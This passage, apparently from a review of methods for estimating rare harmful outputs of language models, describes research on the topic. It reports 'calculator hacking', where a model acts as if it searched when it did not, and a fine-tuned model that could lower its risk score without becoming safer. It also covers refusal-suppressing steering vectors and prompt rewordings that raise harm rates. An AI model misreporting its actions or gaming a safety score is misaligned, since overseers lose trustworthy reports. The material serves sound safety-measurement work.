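A language model can answer the same query safely many times and then harmfully, because its output varies. Each query c therefore has its own probability of a harmful answer, Q(c). A search requires the fleet-wide rate, which is the average of Q(c) over all the queries that users send.

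In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

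The wording of a request can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get round the refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A low probability for one query is therefore weak evidence about the whole fleet.

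A fleet-wide failure rate of 1 in 10 million could mean that every query has that chance of failing, or that 1 query in 5 million fails half the time and the rest never fail. Concentrated failures are easier to deal with, because a developer who finds the dangerous kind of query can search the logs for it. Kim and colleagues found that failures on simple maths problems were strongly concentrated. On a problem asking how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b came when the blue fraction was 2/7.

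### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that got only safe answers in testing may still have a small, measurable probability of a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each test query, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
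2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of queries that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds. There S is 1/n, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest values tend towards a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of its upper tail is almost straight.

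For example, suppose that 1 test query in 100 has a probability of harm above 10<sup>−6</sup>, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The same line gives the share of queries above any level of risk. It can also help forecast the chance of at least one failure in n queries, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over those queries, where p is each query's probability of harm.

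Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

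The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Forecasts of how many queries exceed a given risk, which are more useful for planning a search, were typically off by a factor of about six.

These tests were also easier than a real deployment. Most measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The "deployment" queries came from the same generator as the test queries and outnumbered them by at most about a thousand to one.

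Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They estimated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

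The paper gives two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The true tail may curve away from the line, or the test may contain none of a rare but dangerous kind of query. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't predict the scores of attacks that the test left out. Real messages are probably more varied than queries from one generator, which may be why the method did worse on them.

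Schwarzer and Niekum solve this by fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A gentler version reduced the error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. The model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from one fine-tuned model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the same model before fine-tuning.

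### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. The developer draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then gives each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. With k answers x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>, the estimate for one query is

Q(c) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x<sub>i</sub>) × P(x<sub>i</sub>) / U(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe, P is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and U is the altered model's. If the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model does so 1 time in 10, about 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Their weights, P/U, will average about 1/1,000, so the estimate of the original model's rate will be about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

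Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They keep the two models similar by mixing their word probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

However, the paper checked the method against only 10,000 ordinary answers per query, and left out queries for which none of those answers were harmful. The comparison therefore can't show whether much smaller estimates, such as the paper's estimate of 5 in a trillion, are right.

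The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be misleading if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. In the example above, suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model writes only once in 100,000 answers. A run of 500 samples has a 99.5% chance of missing that kind, and the estimate will then be about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of runs, it will be about 100 times too high. A developer who sees similar results from several runs may wrongly conclude that the estimate is reliable.

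Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to questions instead of answers, which gives a failure rate over a whole set of questions. They fill a maths problem with random names and numbers, see which values appear in the failures, and choose those values more often. For one model and problem, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing. It also distinguished two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But those rates are thousands of times higher than 1 in 10 million. The researchers have to find some failures before they know which values to choose more often, and they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures.

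Physicists have long used similar methods to study rare events in molecules. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used one to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and favored endings that made the text harder to read. They then combined samples collected at several strengths of this preference and corrected for its effect on the estimate.

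### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Adaptive rare-event sampling splits one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. If F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub>, …, F<sub>m</sub> are increasingly severe levels of behaviour and F<sub>m</sub> is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(F<sub>1</sub>) × P(F<sub>2</sub> | F<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(F<sub>m</sub> | F<sub>m−1</sub>)

A tester could run 1,000 prompts, keep the most severe tenth, and make small changes to those until there are 1,000 prompts at that level of severity. Seven stages like this would reach a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million in about 7,000 runs.

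*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system called RARETRAP. The system draws a short list of random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a separate language model to turn them into a prompt. Small changes to the numbers give new prompts. The tester needs only the tested model's answers, so the method also works on commercial models. The researchers tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated some probabilities with as few as 200 runs.

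Researchers measured how often models write far too much and, for the open-weight models, how often they repeat themselves. Both failures can get worse gradually, which makes it possible to estimate their rates in stages. Deleting a user's files is harder to study this way, because a developer would first need a score for how close an agent came to doing it.

RARETRAP's probabilities apply only to its own artificial prompts. Using a different model's vocabulary to make the prompts changes the results substantially. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. A developer can use the figures to compare models, but not as the base rate for a search.

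*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will choose a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu start with the activations that ordinary inputs produce just before the model chooses its next token. They then alter these activations in stages, keeping the ones closest to making the model choose that token, while trying to stay within the normal range.

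The models tested had at most four layers, and choosing one token is much simpler than carrying out a harmful action as an agent. The method also relies on an approximation of how activations normally vary, and any errors in it carry over into the estimate. In most tests the method was more accurate than an older one that tends to overestimate, but the older method did better under a heavy penalty for underestimates. That penalty may suit a developer deciding whether to search for a dangerous failure, because an underestimate can lead them not to look. Importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, which would make any search seem pointless.

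Liu and colleagues work in stages, starting many answers to the same prompt and pausing them at intervals as the model writes. Partial answers that look more likely to become harmful get more copies, and each copy carries a smaller weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous, their combined weight is 1%. The method could replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.002%, and drop some of the others. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. It is correct on average even if the method is poor at picking out dangerous partial answers, though it then needs more samples. Like Angell and colleagues' method, it gives the probability for a single prompt, so a developer would still have to average over a realistic set of prompts.

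### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, uses real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Each conversation is cut off after a user message, and a new model writes the next reply. An AI grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for the released model. After release, the same grader checks the model's real replies.

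The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. Across three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in deployment. When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before.

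But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

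They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they might miss it, assuming that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, they could be 95% confident of finding every new kind more common than about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. They would expect about 20 cases at that rate. Detecting misbehaviour as rare as 1 in 10 million by the same standard would take about 200 million conversations. A sample of 700,000 has a 7% chance of including at least one failure that rare.

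Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, which would be a form of importance sampling. This might find rare failures in familiar situations, but it can't include situations that never came up in the old conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects outside the conversation, and a developer can't safely let an untested model act on live systems. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the results of an agent's actions, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. An AI judge that saw a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator needed extra information to reach this rate, such as the code as it stood at the time. Without that information, the rate was only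 11.6%.

Of the forecasts made with these methods, researchers have compared only the ChatGPT ones with real deployment rates. Jones and colleagues used generated queries, and Schwarzer and Niekum took real messages from an existing collection. Even in the GPT-5.4 comparison, the rarest kind of misbehaviour occurred about once in 45,000 replies, over 200 times as often as one failure in 10 million queries.

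### Judges, changing traffic and attackers

A program can measure the length of an answer, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually takes an AI judge. If the judge wrongly labels 1 safe answer in 100,000 as harmful and the true rate is 1 in 10 million, it will label about 100 safe answers as harmful for every harmful answer it catches. As with rare infections, the Rogan–Gladen correction is then too imprecise, so people have to read the answers that contribute most to the estimate. This won't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

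Comparing a forecast with deployment doesn't reveal the judge's labeling errors if the same judge labels both. OpenAI's forecasts could closely match the measured rates while both were wrong by the same amount.

The estimates also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The rate may change more when a model gets new tools or new kinds of work, as the gap between the intrusion rates in Anthropic's two searches suggests.

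A developer can partly allow for changes in usage by estimating the failure rate separately for each kind of situation. If 1 query in 100,000 involves a certain risky task and the model fails at it 1% of the time, that task contributes 1 failure per 10 million queries. If the task becomes ten times as common, the developer can multiply its contribution by ten without testing the model again.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose queries that work. Someone who finds a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer has a 63% chance of getting at least one by sending it 1,000 times. People also share successful prompts. If 1,000 people each send a prompt ten times a day and it works half the time, they will cause 5,000 failures a day. In a fleet that handles a billion queries a day and would otherwise have 100 failures, those 10,000 extra queries increase failures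 about fiftyfold.
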